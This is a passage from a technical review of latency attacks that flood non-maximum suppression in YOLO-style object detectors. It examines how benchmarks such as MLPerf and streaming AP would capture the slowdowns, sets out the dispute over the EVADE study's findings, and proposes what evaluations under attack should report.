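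Even on clean images, NMS took a noticeable share of the running time. The AP of 52.9% matches that of the large version of YOLOv8, which ran at 71 images per second, or about 14 ms per image. The main NMS step took 2.36 ms, which would be about a sixth of that time and doesn't include filtering or sorting the boxes.

If an evaluator ran this test on images with a universal perturbation, the average time would rise, because the timing includes NMS and the perturbation affects every image. Timing only the network would show almost no change. Both practices continue in 2026. Feng and colleagues included NMS for the YOLO models that need it, while *RiO-DETR* timed only the network, and neither study used attacked images.

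### MLPerf reports slow frames, but only on clean data

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for comparing the speed of machine-learning hardware and software. MLPerf's "edge" suite covers devices outside data centres. In version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) replaced the suite's detector, RetinaNet, with the large version of YOLO11, which uses NMS. The test images are the 1,525 of COCO's 5,000 validation images that MLCommons could legally distribute for commercial use. The model's reference mAP is 53.4%, and a submission must reach at least 95% of that (50.7%), or 99% (52.9%) for the stricter category.

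A program called LoadGen sends the images and records the response times. The edge percentiles below come from MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for version 5.1, and the automotive percentiles come from its page for the separate automotive suite.

| Suite and scenario | When LoadGen sends the next query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, single stream | When the last one finishes | 90th percentile of latency |
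| Edge, multi-stream | When the last one finishes; 8 images per query | 99th percentile of latency |
| Edge, offline | All at the start | Images per second |
| Automotive, single stream | When the last one finishes | 99.9th percentile of latency |
| Automotive, constant stream | At a fixed rate | 99.9th percentile of latency |

The 90th-percentile latency would rise if a perturbation slowed every image, but might not if it slowed fewer than a tenth of them. If an attack added a second to 137 of the 1,525 images, or 9%, the single-stream result might not change. The multi-stream scenario is more sensitive. If 1% of images are slow and LoadGen picks eight at random for each query, about 8% of queries contain at least one slow image, which is enough to raise the 99th percentile.

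None of the edge scenarios lets a backlog build up as it would behind a live camera. In single stream and multi-stream, LoadGen waits for the system to finish before sending the next query, and in the offline scenario all the images are available from the start. Up to version 1.1, the multi-stream rules required LoadGen to send a query at fixed intervals, drop it if the system was still busy, and count it as late. That count is close to the deadline-miss rate that a test for latency attacks needs, but MLCommons removed the rule in version 2.0.

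If someone did run MLPerf on attacked images, the submission would probably fail the accuracy requirement, and its latency might never be published. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the small version of YOLO11 kept only 50% of its original detections even under the cautious attack. A similar loss on the large version would probably put it far below the 50.7% minimum. To meet that minimum, submitters probably also have to use the low confidence threshold of an accuracy test, which would slow the clean run.

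MLPerf covers energy use, which most detector benchmarks omit. Submitters can measure the whole system's power at the wall socket, and MLCommons publishes the energy per stream. These measurements could reveal extra work that doesn't make any frames late, but not which stage caused it.

### The automotive suite comes closer to a live camera

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) describes a suite with two detection tasks. SSD, an older detector that uses NMS, finds objects in synthetic driving images of 3840 by 2160 pixels. BEVFormer-tiny finds them in three dimensions from six camera images at once. A third task labels every pixel in the image. The suite reports 99.9th-percentile latency because rare delays matter for safety. A higher percentile would have made each run take too long.

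In the constant-stream scenario, LoadGen sends SSD 15 images per second, one every 66.7 ms, whether or not the system is ready. If an attack raised the processing time from 40 to 66 ms, the system would still keep up and the reported latency would be about 66 ms. At 70 ms, it would fall 3.3 ms further behind with every frame. If it processed every frame in order, it would be more than five minutes late by the end of a 100,000-query run. The test would therefore show clearly whether the system keeps up, but the five-minute delay would mostly reflect the length of the run.

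The benchmark's first round, in July 2025, had nine submissions from two organizations, and no submission ran SSD in this scenario. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still listed the same scenarios and percentile in June 2026.

Shojaei and colleagues recognize that NMS takes longer when a scene contains more objects. They consider their synthetic images varied enough because each shows about 36 objects, which is comparable to real driving datasets. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but an attack can create thousands of candidate boxes in an image of an empty road.

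Adding a single attacked image could expose the problem. The rules list a library of 128 images for SSD and 6,636 queries for a single-stream run, so each image would appear about 52 times if LoadGen drew from them evenly. One slow image would then account for 0.8% of the queries, far more than the 0.1% above the 99.9th percentile. The evaluator would have to check that the timed part includes NMS, because Shojaei and colleagues say post-processing happens when the system returns its results, which leaves the exact boundary of the timed part unclear.

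### A delay measured in frames

Some video benchmarks measure detection delay but not running time. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) proposed "average delay", based on the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection. They found that most of the video detectors they tested preserved AP well but took much longer to detect new objects.

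Average delay would reveal an attack that hides a pedestrian for the first ten frames, but not one that slows the detector down, because the evaluator runs the detector on recorded video and waits for each result. A detector that takes 10 ms per frame and one that takes 10 seconds have the same average delay if they output the same boxes.

### How streaming AP works

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) accounts for how the world changes while a detector is working. If a detector takes 200 ms, its boxes show where the cars were 200 ms ago. An ordinary accuracy test compares these boxes with the old image, so it does not measure the effect of the delay. Streaming AP compares them with the scene at the time the boxes are used.

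The calculation goes like this:

1. The camera records frame *i* at time *tᵢ*, and the true boxes at that moment are *yᵢ*.
2. The detector works at its own pace, skipping frames if necessary. It finishes its *j*-th output, *ŷⱼ*, at time *sⱼ*.
3. At each *tᵢ*, the evaluator takes the latest output that was finished before that moment.
4. The evaluator calculates AP from all these pairs, as in an ordinary test.

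In symbols, the output in use at time *t* is

*φ*(*t*) = the largest *j* for which *sⱼ* < *t*

and, for a video with *T* frames,

streaming AP = AP of the pairs (*yᵢ*, *ŷ*_*φ*(*tᵢ*)), for *i* = 1, …, *T*

An output stays in use until the next one replaces it. *CorrDiff* (2025) notes that several consecutive frames can therefore share one output when processing takes longer than the interval between frames. Even a fast detector takes some time to process a frame, so the evaluator compares its output with the next frame at the earliest. In an example from *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), the evaluator compares a slower detector's output for frame 1 with the true boxes of frame 3, and the result for frame 2 is missing.

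Li and colleagues tested detectors on 24 driving videos at 30 frames per second, with annotated boxes in every frame. Their most accurate detector, Hybrid Task Cascade, scored an AP of 38.0 in the ordinary test and a streaming AP of 6.2 with the same network and weights. It needed 700 ms per frame on a GTX 1080 Ti, so each output was 700 ms old when it was ready. The output then stayed in use for about another 700 ms, by which time it was up to 42 frames behind the scene.

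The fastest detectors didn't do well either:

| System | Time per frame (ms) | Streaming AP |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade, full resolution | 700.5 | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth scale | 31.2 | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half scale | 56.7 | 12.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, with better scheduling | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, with scheduling and forecasting | 56.7 | 16.7 |

RetinaNet met the 33 ms deadline only when the image was shrunk so much that it missed most objects. The best single detector took 56.7 ms, so its deadline-miss rate would be 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that requiring every result before the next frame is too strict, and that a system should be free to take longer if that improves its estimate of the present scene. Streaming AP and the deadline-miss rate can therefore lead to different conclusions about a latency attack, and which to trust depends on whether the rest of the vehicle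 can use a late result.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector draws perfect boxes around a car that is 60 pixels wide and moves sideways by 10 pixels per frame. After *d* frames of delay, the old box and the car's true position are 10*d* pixels apart. They share a width of 60 − 10*d* pixels and together cover 60 + 10*d*, so

IoU = (60 − 10*d*) / (60 + 10*d*)

| Delay (frames) | IoU | COCO thresholds at which the box counts as correct |
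|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | none |
| 4 | 0.20 | none |

If the whole test consists of cars like this one, ordinary AP is 1 at any speed. A detector that takes 20 ms always has a delay of one frame, and its streaming AP is 0.5.

Now suppose an attack raises the processing time to 50 ms without changing the boxes. If the system always starts on the newest frame, the delay repeats in a pattern of 2, 3 and 3 frames. Only a third of the boxes are correct, and only at the lowest IoU threshold. At that threshold, precision and recall are both about 1/3, so AP is about 0.11. AP is zero at the other nine thresholds, so streaming AP, the average over all ten, falls to about 0.01.

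### The closest evidence comes from busy computers

No published study seems to have measured streaming AP under a latency attack. *TrackFlood* and *SlowPerception* report latencies instead. The "end-to-end" times in *TrackFlood* leave out image preprocessing and output decoding, so an evaluator would need to add both before using the times to calculate streaming AP.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *DaDe*, carried out something close to the missing experiment, although they weren't studying attacks. They slowed detectors by running up to three models at once on the same GPU, then measured streaming AP on the same driving dataset:

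| Detector | 24 ms on average | 39 ms | 63 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX, no forecasting | 31.7 | 23.0 | 19.2 |
| StreamYOLO, predicts one frame ahead | 36.7 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| DaDe, adjusts its prediction to the delay | 36.7 | 29.8 | 27.2 |

YOLOX lost 8.7 points when the average delay rose by 15 ms, and only 3.8 more when it rose by another 24 ms. The first increase pushed many frames past the 33 ms interval, which probably explains why it lowered the score more. Since the competing models didn't change the images, the loss came from delay alone. A latency attack that slowed YOLOX as much should lower the score by a similar amount, plus any loss from worse detections.

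### What streaming AP can miss

Streaming AP changes in steps as processing time rises. At 30 frames per second, any processing time under 33 ms leads to the same pairing of detections with frames, so a detector that slows from 15 to 30 ms keeps the same score if its boxes don't change. On a desktop card, the average time under Groundswell's cautious attack on YOLOv5s stayed below that limit, so the delay by itself would probably have had little effect on streaming AP. A rise from 32 to 34 ms, however, could lower the score by several points. The evaluator should therefore publish the frame times too.

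The score also depends on how fast objects move across the image. If nothing moves, the old boxes are still right, and even a delay of several seconds doesn't lower the score. If a bus 600 pixels wide moves sideways by 10 pixels per frame, its old box still has an IoU of 0.88 with its new position after four frames. Test videos for latency attacks should therefore include plenty of fast crossing traffic and turns, or the evaluator should score moving objects separately.

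A delay can be most dangerous when a new object appears, but it may hardly affect the score. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and stays visible for 10 seconds. If the detector is half a second late, it misses the pedestrian in 15 of 300 frames, which lowers recall for that person by 5%. Average precision gives those 15 frames the same weight as any others, although a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that half second.

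Forecasting where objects will be can offset the effect of a delay on the score. In tests by Jo and colleagues, DaDe, which uses forecasting, scored higher at 63 ms than plain YOLOX did at 39 ms. If the deployed system has a forecaster, the test should include it, but the forecaster's benefit depends on objects continuing to move as expected.

Streaming results from different hardware are hard to compare. *Learned Two-Plane Perspective Prior based Image Resampling for Efficient Object Detection* (2023) repeated its tests on a Titan X because published streaming results came from other GPUs. *Are We Ready for Vision Centric Driving Streaming Perception* (2023), which extends streaming evaluation to three-dimensional detection, found that one forecasting method improved the streaming score by about 2% on an RTX 3090, 3% on an RTX 2070S and 16% on an older GTX 1060. Streaming AP scores a detector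 on a particular computer, so an evaluator can't apply a result from a desktop card to a Jetson.

Very long delays produce a floor effect in streaming AP. *SlowPerception* reports an average latency of 8.26 seconds for universal digital perturbations, with a minimum of about 2.7 seconds. Hybrid Task Cascade had already lost most of its score at 0.7 seconds. In moving traffic, streaming AP would probably be close to zero at both delays, so it couldn't show that one attack caused three times the delay of the other. It also doesn't measure energy use, so an attack that drains a battery without delaying the boxes wouldn't change the score.

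### Separating delay from lost detections

A single streaming AP score isn't enough to tell whether an attack made a detector slower, less accurate, or both. Latency attacks often make a detector lose correct detections as well as slow down, and either effect can lower streaming AP. A detector that loses half its boxes but runs at its usual speed might score the same as one that outputs all of them late.

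The simulator that Li and colleagues built offers a way to tell these apart. It lets the evaluator assign a running time to each stage instead of measuring it live. The evaluator can therefore save the clean and attacked boxes for every frame, measure both sets of frame times on the real device, and then combine them in all four ways. The table continues the earlier example, now with an attack that also makes the detector lose 40% of the cars. Any phantoms rank below the real cars:

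| Boxes | Frame times | Streaming AP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean (20 ms) | 0.500 |
| Attacked | Clean (20 ms) | 0.300 |
| Clean | Attacked (50 ms) | 0.011 |
| Attacked | Attacked (50 ms) | 0.007 |

The lost detections alone would lower the score by 0.2, and the delay alone would lower it by 0.489. Together they lower it by 0.493, less than the sum, because a car that the detector misses can't also be detected in the wrong place. Without the two middle rows, an evaluator might attribute the whole drop to lost detections and try to fix only those.

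Annotation is another obstacle, since streaming AP needs ground-truth boxes at a high frame rate and most video datasets have them for only some frames. Li and colleagues filled the gaps by running a slow, accurate detector offline on every frame and treating its boxes as ground truth. The resulting scores correlated at 0.9925 with those based on human annotation. In a test of latency attacks, these substitute boxes must come from the clean video, because the perturbation could otherwise add phantom objects to the ground truth.

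### What each benchmark would need

The middle column assumes that an evaluator gives each benchmark attacked images but otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| Type of benchmark | What it would detect | Smallest useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness benchmark, such as *PADetBench* | Missing or misplaced detections | Add a latency attack, count candidates before any cap and time each image |
| Speed table without NMS | Almost nothing | Time everything up to the final boxes |
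| Speed table with NMS, such as the RT-DETR test | A higher average time | Use the deployed confidence threshold and report high percentiles |
| MLPerf edge | Slowdowns that affect enough images, and extra energy where submitters measure power | Publish attacked latency even when accuracy falls below the limit |
| MLPerf Automotive, constant stream | A system that can't keep up with the camera, if the timed part includes NMS | Report the share of late frames and the size of the backlog |
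| Average delay in frames | New objects that the detector takes more frames to find | Convert the delay to seconds, including processing time |
| Streaming AP | Lost detections, and delays long enough for objects to move | Score all four combinations of clean and attacked boxes and frame times |

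## Do the reported slowdowns survive realistic deployment?

Many of the reported slowdowns shrink in realistic deployment, and some nearly disappear. On recent YOLO models with NMS on a desktop GPU, published attacks add only a few milliseconds. On YOLOv5, they can add hundreds of milliseconds on a small board, and perhaps two seconds when NMS runs on a CPU. Researchers disagree about which of these cases resembles a deployed system, and about whether the best-known sceptical study measured the right quantity.

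### The case that the attacks are "just fantasy"

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Jean-Philippe Monteuuis, Cong Chen and Jonathan Petit introduced a framework called EVADE to check whether an attack works in practice. They applied it to the four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and the variant of Phantom Sponges by Schoof and colleagues. They generated 114 sets of attacked images. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms, 3 export formats, 8-bit quantization (which stores a network's numbers as small integers), 3 datasets and 3 defences.

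Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that the attacks, in their current form, don't produce the latency increases their developers claim and don't transfer to other models. They also found that the delays stay within the limits of the tasks that use the detector's output, and that all three defences worked.

Monteuuis and Petit don't dismiss latency attacks in general. They also worked with Wang and colleagues on CP-FREEZER, which delayed cooperative perception by seconds per frame, and with Muller and colleagues on DetStorm, the projector attack. EVADE left out DetStorm because the attack's code isn't public. EVADE argues that DetStorm has the same weaknesses as Phantom Sponges, but Gu and colleagues point out that this is an inference, not a test result.

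Including Daedalus also makes the conclusion look broader than it is. Daedalus was designed to ruin the detector's output, so its failure to cause delay is weak evidence about attacks that aim for delay.

### Does a perturbation work on another model or another street?

EVADE's most convincing evidence is on transfer. A perturbation computed for one YOLO version or size didn't work on the others, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the victim runs. This agrees with an earlier result from Shapira and colleagues, whose perturbation for YOLOv5s sent only 10 candidates into NMS on YOLOv3.

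Groundswell is consistent with this finding, because Xia and colleagues trained a new perturbation for each model. The notes published with its code list transfer across YOLOv5s, YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s among the paper's main claims, but only the method was transferred, not a perturbation. The code can also train one perturbation on several models, choosing a model at random for each batch. That might produce a perturbation that works on all of them, but the published comparison uses only perturbations trained on a single model.

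However, the attacker may not need transfer between models if the target uses public weights. Xia and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that runs Autoware with YOLOv5's public weights. EVADE converted the model to another export format and found that all four attacks still worked, which partly supports Xia and colleagues' point. A company that downloads public weights and only exports them for its own hardware therefore remains exposed. If it retrains the model on its own images, the attack must again transfer to a different model.

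Only Overload also survived 8-bit quantization, possibly because of the attacks' different objectives. Phantom Sponges' objective leaves its phantoms just above the confidence threshold, where a small rounding error can push them below it, while Overload's leaves them further above it.

There is also some evidence that an attacker can create phantom objects without knowing the model. *Steal Now, Attack Later*, by Gu and colleagues, collects reusable adversarial components in advance and combines them into images full of phantoms. The method worked on several common detectors and on Google's commercial vision service, for under a dollar per image. However, the tests didn't time the detectors on a deployment device, so they didn't show that the phantoms cause a delay.

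A change of scene is harder for the attacker to overcome. In EVADE's tests, the universal perturbations from both versions of Phantom Sponges failed on a new dataset, even when the old and new datasets both showed driving scenes. Overload avoids this problem only by computing a new perturbation for each image, which is hard to do on live video.

Even a change in brightness can weaken a universal perturbation. Xia and colleagues trained one Groundswell perturbation at normal brightness and another on randomly brightened and darkened images. They then changed the test images' brightness, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

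| Perturbation | Candidates at normal brightness | Candidates after darkening by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at normal brightness | 15,505 | 6,132 |
| Trained at varied brightness | 14,412 | 9,555 |

Darkening removed 60% of the first perturbation's candidates, which would cut the potential comparisons in NMS by about 84%. Training at varied brightness limited the loss to 34%. Attackers can therefore adapt the perturbation to one kind of variation with little loss of effectiveness under normal conditions. But the experiment only changed pixel values in a file, without a printed sticker, lens or projector, and according to the notes with the code, the perturbations were not optimized for physical use.

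Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that a camera mounted at a different height or angle could put the perturbation in the wrong part of the image. They suggest keeping a small collection of perturbations for different mounting positions, but they haven't tested this.

### How EVADE reached its verdict on hardware

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how NMS time grew with the number of synthetic boxes, rather than timing each attack on each of the seven platforms. They compared these times with application budgets of 100 to 500 ms. With NMS on a GPU, exceeding these budgets would have taken more boxes than the detectors can produce.

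This argument is stronger in one respect than a test of four attacks, because it also covers perturbations that nobody has found yet. But it holds only under the conditions of the synthetic-box test. If that test uses a different NMS implementation or starts with the boxes already in place, it may not reproduce the slow transfers between the GPU and the main processor that Wang and colleagues found in their work on Underload.

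Measurements on small boards show that EVADE's conclusion doesn't hold for all GPU devices. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a Jetson NX, Overload raised YOLOv5s's median time to more than twice EVADE's strictest budget. The conclusion could still be right for faster platforms, or for software that keeps all of NMS on the GPU.

EVADE's method doesn't directly test its claim that the attacks fail to produce the advertised slowdowns, either. Other researchers have re-run the attacks, with mixed results. Schoof and colleagues got a much smaller slowdown from Phantom Sponges than its developers did. But when Xia and colleagues re-ran the most aggressive setting of Phantom Sponges on an RTX 3090, YOLOv5s went from 15.2 to 39.8 ms per image, or 2.6 times the clean time. The attack does slow that model, but the size of the slowdown varies between studies.

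Gu and colleagues also object that EVADE tested only YOLO detectors. The time needed to compare two boxes depends on the type of box. A maximum of 8,000 candidates keeps the delay small only if each comparison is fast, which it probably wasn't for the rotated three-dimensional boxes in CP-FREEZER.

### Why a limit of 10 boxes doesn't show that NMS ran faster

EVADE's main metric is the number of boxes left after NMS. Monteuuis and colleagues reasonably prefer a count to a time because counts are easier to reproduce on other hardware. But the time NMS takes depends mainly on the number of candidates that enter it, which this metric doesn't measure.

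One of the three defences tested was to lower *max_det*, the maximum number of boxes that Ultralytics' software outputs per image. At the default limit of 300, the four attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes. At a limit of 10, they left 6 to 8, compared with 5 for clean images under the same limit.

The count had to fall because it can't exceed the limit. But the software applies the limit only after NMS finishes, so NMS does the same work at either setting.

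Gu and colleagues explain that the NMS routine Ultralytics used, from PyTorch's companion library torchvision, finds all the surviving boxes before the software shortens the list. The lower limit therefore doesn't make NMS faster, though it could with different code. NMS processes boxes in order of confidence, so a program that needs only ten could stop after keeping ten. With 8,000 candidates, it would make at most 80,000 comparisons, while the full procedure could need 32 million. Ultralytics now offers its own routine with "early termination", but says its results exactly match torchvision's, so the routine presumably stops when no candidates remain rather than when it has kept enough boxes.

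The lower limit protects the next stage, since a tracker receives at most 10 new boxes per frame instead of 300. But the team chose 10 with COCO's everyday photographs in mind. MLPerf's synthetic driving images contain about 36 objects each, so a limit of 10 would discard at least 26 of them.

The reported box counts are inconsistent. If an attack leaves an average of 300 boxes per image under a limit of 300, every image must have reached the limit. Lowering the limit to 10 should then leave exactly 10 boxes per image, not 6 to 8. Some other setting may have changed between the two tests.

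The published attacks used a *max_det* of 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications. Their objection is valid for a tracker's workload, but the setting doesn't affect the NMS times in those papers, for the same reason that lowering it to 10 doesn't make NMS faster.

### The other two defences

The remaining defences change the image before it reaches the detector, so they could reduce the work in NMS. PDM-Pure uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove adversarial patterns. On YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8, it reduced the box count under all four attacks to 5, the same as for clean images. JPEG compression did nearly as well, except that Overload still left 55 boxes on YOLOv8n and Daedalus left 64 on YOLOv12n.

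The JPEG result matters more for deployment because many cameras compress their images anyway. An attack that works only on uncompressed files may not reach the detector intact. PDM-Pure is less practical unless it's fast, since it has to process every frame and could add more delay than the attack does.

Gu and colleagues note that nobody tested either defence against an attacker who expects it. In a related problem, attacks force an image classifier to send difficult images to a cloud server. Attackers who adapted to the defence there defeated all twelve simple image transformations tested, including JPEG. This makes success against unmodified attacks weaker evidence that a defence works, though it doesn't prove that JPEG would fail for detectors.

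The defence results that Gu and colleagues cite also come from YOLOv8 and YOLOv12 models. YOLOv8 has a low candidate limit, so there was little NMS delay to remove. A test that measured NMS time on YOLOv5 would be more useful. Schoof and colleagues ran one for a different defence, which resizes the image, and found that it cut NMS time by 90% on a large YOLOv5 under attack.

### How settings decide the verdict

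Gu and colleagues also criticize the original attack papers for not stating the settings that matter most: input size, confidence threshold, the limit on candidates entering NMS, and the NMS implementation. Changing any of these can make a serious slowdown negligible, or the reverse.

EVADE notes that the maximum number of candidates has fallen in newer YOLO versions, from about 25,000 in YOLOv5 to 8,000 in YOLOv8. Those limits apply to 640×640 images. If a developer doubles the side to 1,280 pixels to detect distant pedestrians, both models produce more than the maximum of 30,000 candidates that Ultralytics' software passes to NMS, so YOLOv8 would lose its advantage. Its NMS could then make 450 million comparisons, about 13 times the maximum at 640×640.

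**Confidence threshold.** Groundswell, like Phantom Sponges, stops raising a prediction's confidence once it reaches the threshold, which Xia and colleagues set to 0.25. If the deployed detector uses 0.4, many of these phantom predictions should be discarded before NMS. An attacker who knows that threshold could aim for 0.4, but would have to raise every phantom's confidence further within the same perturbation budget.

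Roboflow, which provides software for running detectors, limits the number of candidates to 3,000 by default, a tenth of Ultralytics' default. If its program applies that limit before NMS, as the setting's name suggests, NMS makes at most 4.5 million comparisons, compared with 317 million for YOLOv5 without a limit. Shapira and colleagues measured an NMS time of only 5.4 ms for about 3,000 candidates. A perturbation that causes a problem in one software package could therefore be hardly noticeable in another, even with the same model.

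Even by EVADE's analysis, running NMS on a CPU can delay YOLOv5 by up to 2 seconds. YOLOv8 has a third as many candidates, so if NMS time grows quadratically, its maximum delay would be about a ninth as long, or about 200 ms. That would fit within a limit of 500 ms but not one of 100 ms.

**Deadline.** The table applies three deadlines to measured average times for YOLOv5s, including some of those that Xia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues reported:

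| Attack and device | Clean (ms) | Attacked (ms) | 30 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell, cautious, RTX 4080 | 8.6 | 19.2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Groundswell, intermediate, RTX 3080 | 10.5 | 42.6 | Missed | Met | Met |
| Overload, Jetson Orin NX | 30.3 | 100.8 | Missed, even without an attack | Missed | Met |
| Overload, Jetson Xavier NX | 57.7 | 447.2 | Missed, even without an attack | Missed | Met |

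With a deadline of 500 ms, none of these attacks matters. With a deadline of 30 ms, the intermediate Groundswell attack succeeds on a fast desktop card while the detector keeps 43% of its original detections. Both Jetson boards are too slow to meet the 30 ms deadline even without an attack.

Neither side has an authoritative deadline for judging the slowdowns. The 30 ms limit in the Groundswell paper comes from a 2023 article by GSA Forum, not from a safety standard. Gu and colleagues point out that the official levels of driving automation don't specify a single deadline for perception, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the rest of the vehicle's design. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.4 metres in 30 ms, 1.4 metres in 100 ms and 7 metres in 500 ms.

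EVADE also seems to set its budgets for each frame separately, which leaves out the backlog that can build up behind a live camera. For a system that processes every frame, the interval between frames is the more relevant limit. EVADE's lower budget is reasonable if a system drops old frames and its planner can tolerate results that are 100 ms old.

### What both sides can accept, and what would settle the rest

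Both sides can accept that a slowdown factor describes a particular combination of attack, model and settings, rather than the attack alone. The evidence also supports EVADE's claim that the universal perturbations it tested are fragile. An attacker needs the right model and similar scenes, and newer YOLO versions can be delayed less at the usual image size. But EVADE's critics are right that attacks can still delay YOLOv5 by hundreds of milliseconds on a slow device, and that the box counts don't rule this out.

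Gu and colleagues note that NMS time under attack has not been measured at different limits on the number of candidates that enter NMS. An evaluator could run images from all four attacks with Ultralytics' *max_nms* set to 30,000, 10,000, 3,000 and 1,000 in turn, leaving *max_det* at 300. Timing NMS and the whole detector at each setting, on a GPU and on a CPU, would replace EVADE's inference with direct measurements. The evaluator would also have to run the same settings on crowded clean images to see how many real objects each limit removes.

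A limit of this kind would probably work well. Clean driving images produce only about 100 candidates at the usual threshold, so a limit of 1,000 should rarely affect them. In TrackShield, a defence for trackers, limiting the items that enter each round of matching was enough to cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 ms. But Overload's confident phantoms could fill the 1,000 places and push out real objects, so the evaluator would also need to measure accuracy on the attacked images. If the limit keeps NMS on time without losing real objects, developers can fix the problem by changing one default. If real objects are lost, the attack still succeeds, but by lowering accuracy, which an ordinary mAP test would catch.

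## What should an evaluation under attack report?

An evaluator should report a detector's accuracy, the work it did and the time it took, on the same frames with and without the attack, along with every setting that affects those numbers. If the attack papers had done this, readers could have used them to settle much of the dispute over the slowdowns. The field has no agreed reporting format, and the closest thing to one is a list of five reporting dimensions that Gu and colleagues propose in their September 2026 survey.

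### The five dimensions

Tests of ordinary adversarial attacks became easier to compare once researchers routinely stated the attacker's knowledge, the perturbation norm and the success rate. Gu and colleagues want something similar for latency attacks:

1. Threat model: what the attacker can change, what they know about the system, and how large a perturbation or how many queries they may use.
2. Cost metric: at least one work count, such as candidates entering NMS, next to any time in milliseconds.
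3. Clean baseline: the cost without the attack, and whether it comes from average clean inputs or the most expensive ones.
4. Downstream effect: a result for the whole system, such as the deadline-miss rate or the collision rate.
5. Interaction with defences: whether the attack faced any of the caps or monitors that a deployed system would have.

The baseline matters because a large slowdown factor can mean a small delay. The slowest clean input also helps in choosing a cap on the number of candidates sent to NMS. If the most crowded clean frame sends 400 candidates and an attacked frame sends 12,000, a cap of 1,000 separates them, but if the clean frame sends 3,000, the same cap would cut candidates from it too.

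Gu and colleagues argue that a fivefold slowdown is harmless in operation if the system still meets its deadline, while a 1.5-fold slowdown that makes it miss the deadline is catastrophic. This is mostly right for a system that has the computer to itself, but a fivefold slowdown can still drain a battery or take computing time from other programs.

The survey's list of five dimensions omits accuracy, although the survey does call for measuring accuracy and timing together. An evaluator should add accuracy as a sixth dimension, because without it a reader can't tell whether an ordinary mAP test would have caught the attack.

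### A minimum report

The evaluation could follow these steps:

1. Fix the model, device, power mode, software versions, thresholds and caps as they will be in deployment.
2. Choose the deadline and the pass mark before running any attack.
3. Compute the perturbations on one set of video clips and test them on another.
4. Run the test frames clean, with random noise of the same size, and attacked.
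5. Save the boxes, the candidate count and the time for every frame.
6. Repeat with several perturbations and at least two attack strengths.

Choosing the deadline first prevents the evaluator from picking one that suits the result. Splitting the data by clip rather than by frame prevents nearly identical images from appearing in both the training and test sets. *TrackFlood* describes its 593 main test frames as a fifth of one pool, with the perturbations trained on the rest, so neighbouring frames may have been split between the two sets. It reports results for four complete test clips, which avoid this problem, and publishes a list of the 593 frames so that others can check them.

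The noise run shows whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. In a small check with YOLOv10, *TrackFlood* reported 7.5 detections per clean frame, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of noise, and 10.5 under attack. The check used only six frames and did not measure timing on the device, and *TrackFlood* calls it indicative only.

Each item in the minimum report prevents a particular mistake:

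| What to report, clean and attacked | Mistake that its absence permits |
|---|---|
| mAP, and precision at the deployed threshold | Treating an attack that ruins the detections as a stealthy one |
| Candidates entering NMS, before and after any cap | Missing a flood because the test computer was fast |
| Median end-to-end time | Mistaking a few very slow frames for a general slowdown |
| 99th percentile of end-to-end time | Missing an attack that works on only a few images in a hundred |
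| Deadline-miss rate | Treating a harmless delay as a failure, or the reverse |
| Hardware, software versions, thresholds, caps and timed stages | Applying the result to a system that behaves differently |

All of these numbers must come from the same attack at the same strength. Otherwise a paper can combine the accuracy under a weak attack with the delay under a strong one. Readers of *Phantom Sponges* might do this with its 77% recall and 16 frames per second. For a detector without NMS, the evaluator should report the number of boxes the detector passes to the next stage instead of the candidate count.

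### A sample report

The numbers below are invented. They describe a YOLO detector with 640×640 input on a small board, tested on 2,000 frames from 20 clips. The attacker knows the model and adds one universal perturbation with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The confidence threshold is 0.25, NMS accepts up to 30,000 candidates, and the program outputs at most 300 boxes. Latency runs from the arrival of a frame until the next program can read the boxes. The detector passes if no more than 1% of frames miss the 50 ms deadline.

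| Measure (invented numbers) | Clean | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Precision at 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Candidates entering NMS, median | 90 | 88 | 12,000 |
| NMS time, median (ms) | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| End-to-end time, median (ms) | 28 | 28 | 46 |
| End-to-end time, 99th percentile (ms) | 34 | 35 | 71 |
| Frames later than 50 ms | 0.1% | 0.1% | 38% |

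A robustness test that reported only mAP would show no effect. The precision and the candidate count show that the detector is producing many phantom objects, and the noise column shows that random pixel changes of the same size don't cause this. NMS time and end-to-end time both rise by 18 ms, so the delay comes from NMS.

The median frame still meets the deadline under attack, so an evaluator who reported only the median might pass this detector. The detector fails because 38% of frames are late, which exceeds the 1% limit for passing and is 37.9 percentage points more than on clean input.

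A slightly stronger attack could also make the result much worse. The other stages take 26 ms, so a frame is late once NMS takes more than 24 ms, and NMS already takes 20 ms on the typical attacked frame. This detector can make 25,200 predictions. If NMS time grows quadratically, processing all of them would take about 88 ms, so a stronger perturbation could make nearly every frame late. Gu and colleagues ask for the figures needed for this kind of calculation, which are the slowed stage's share of the clean time, the most work that stage can be given, and the deadline.

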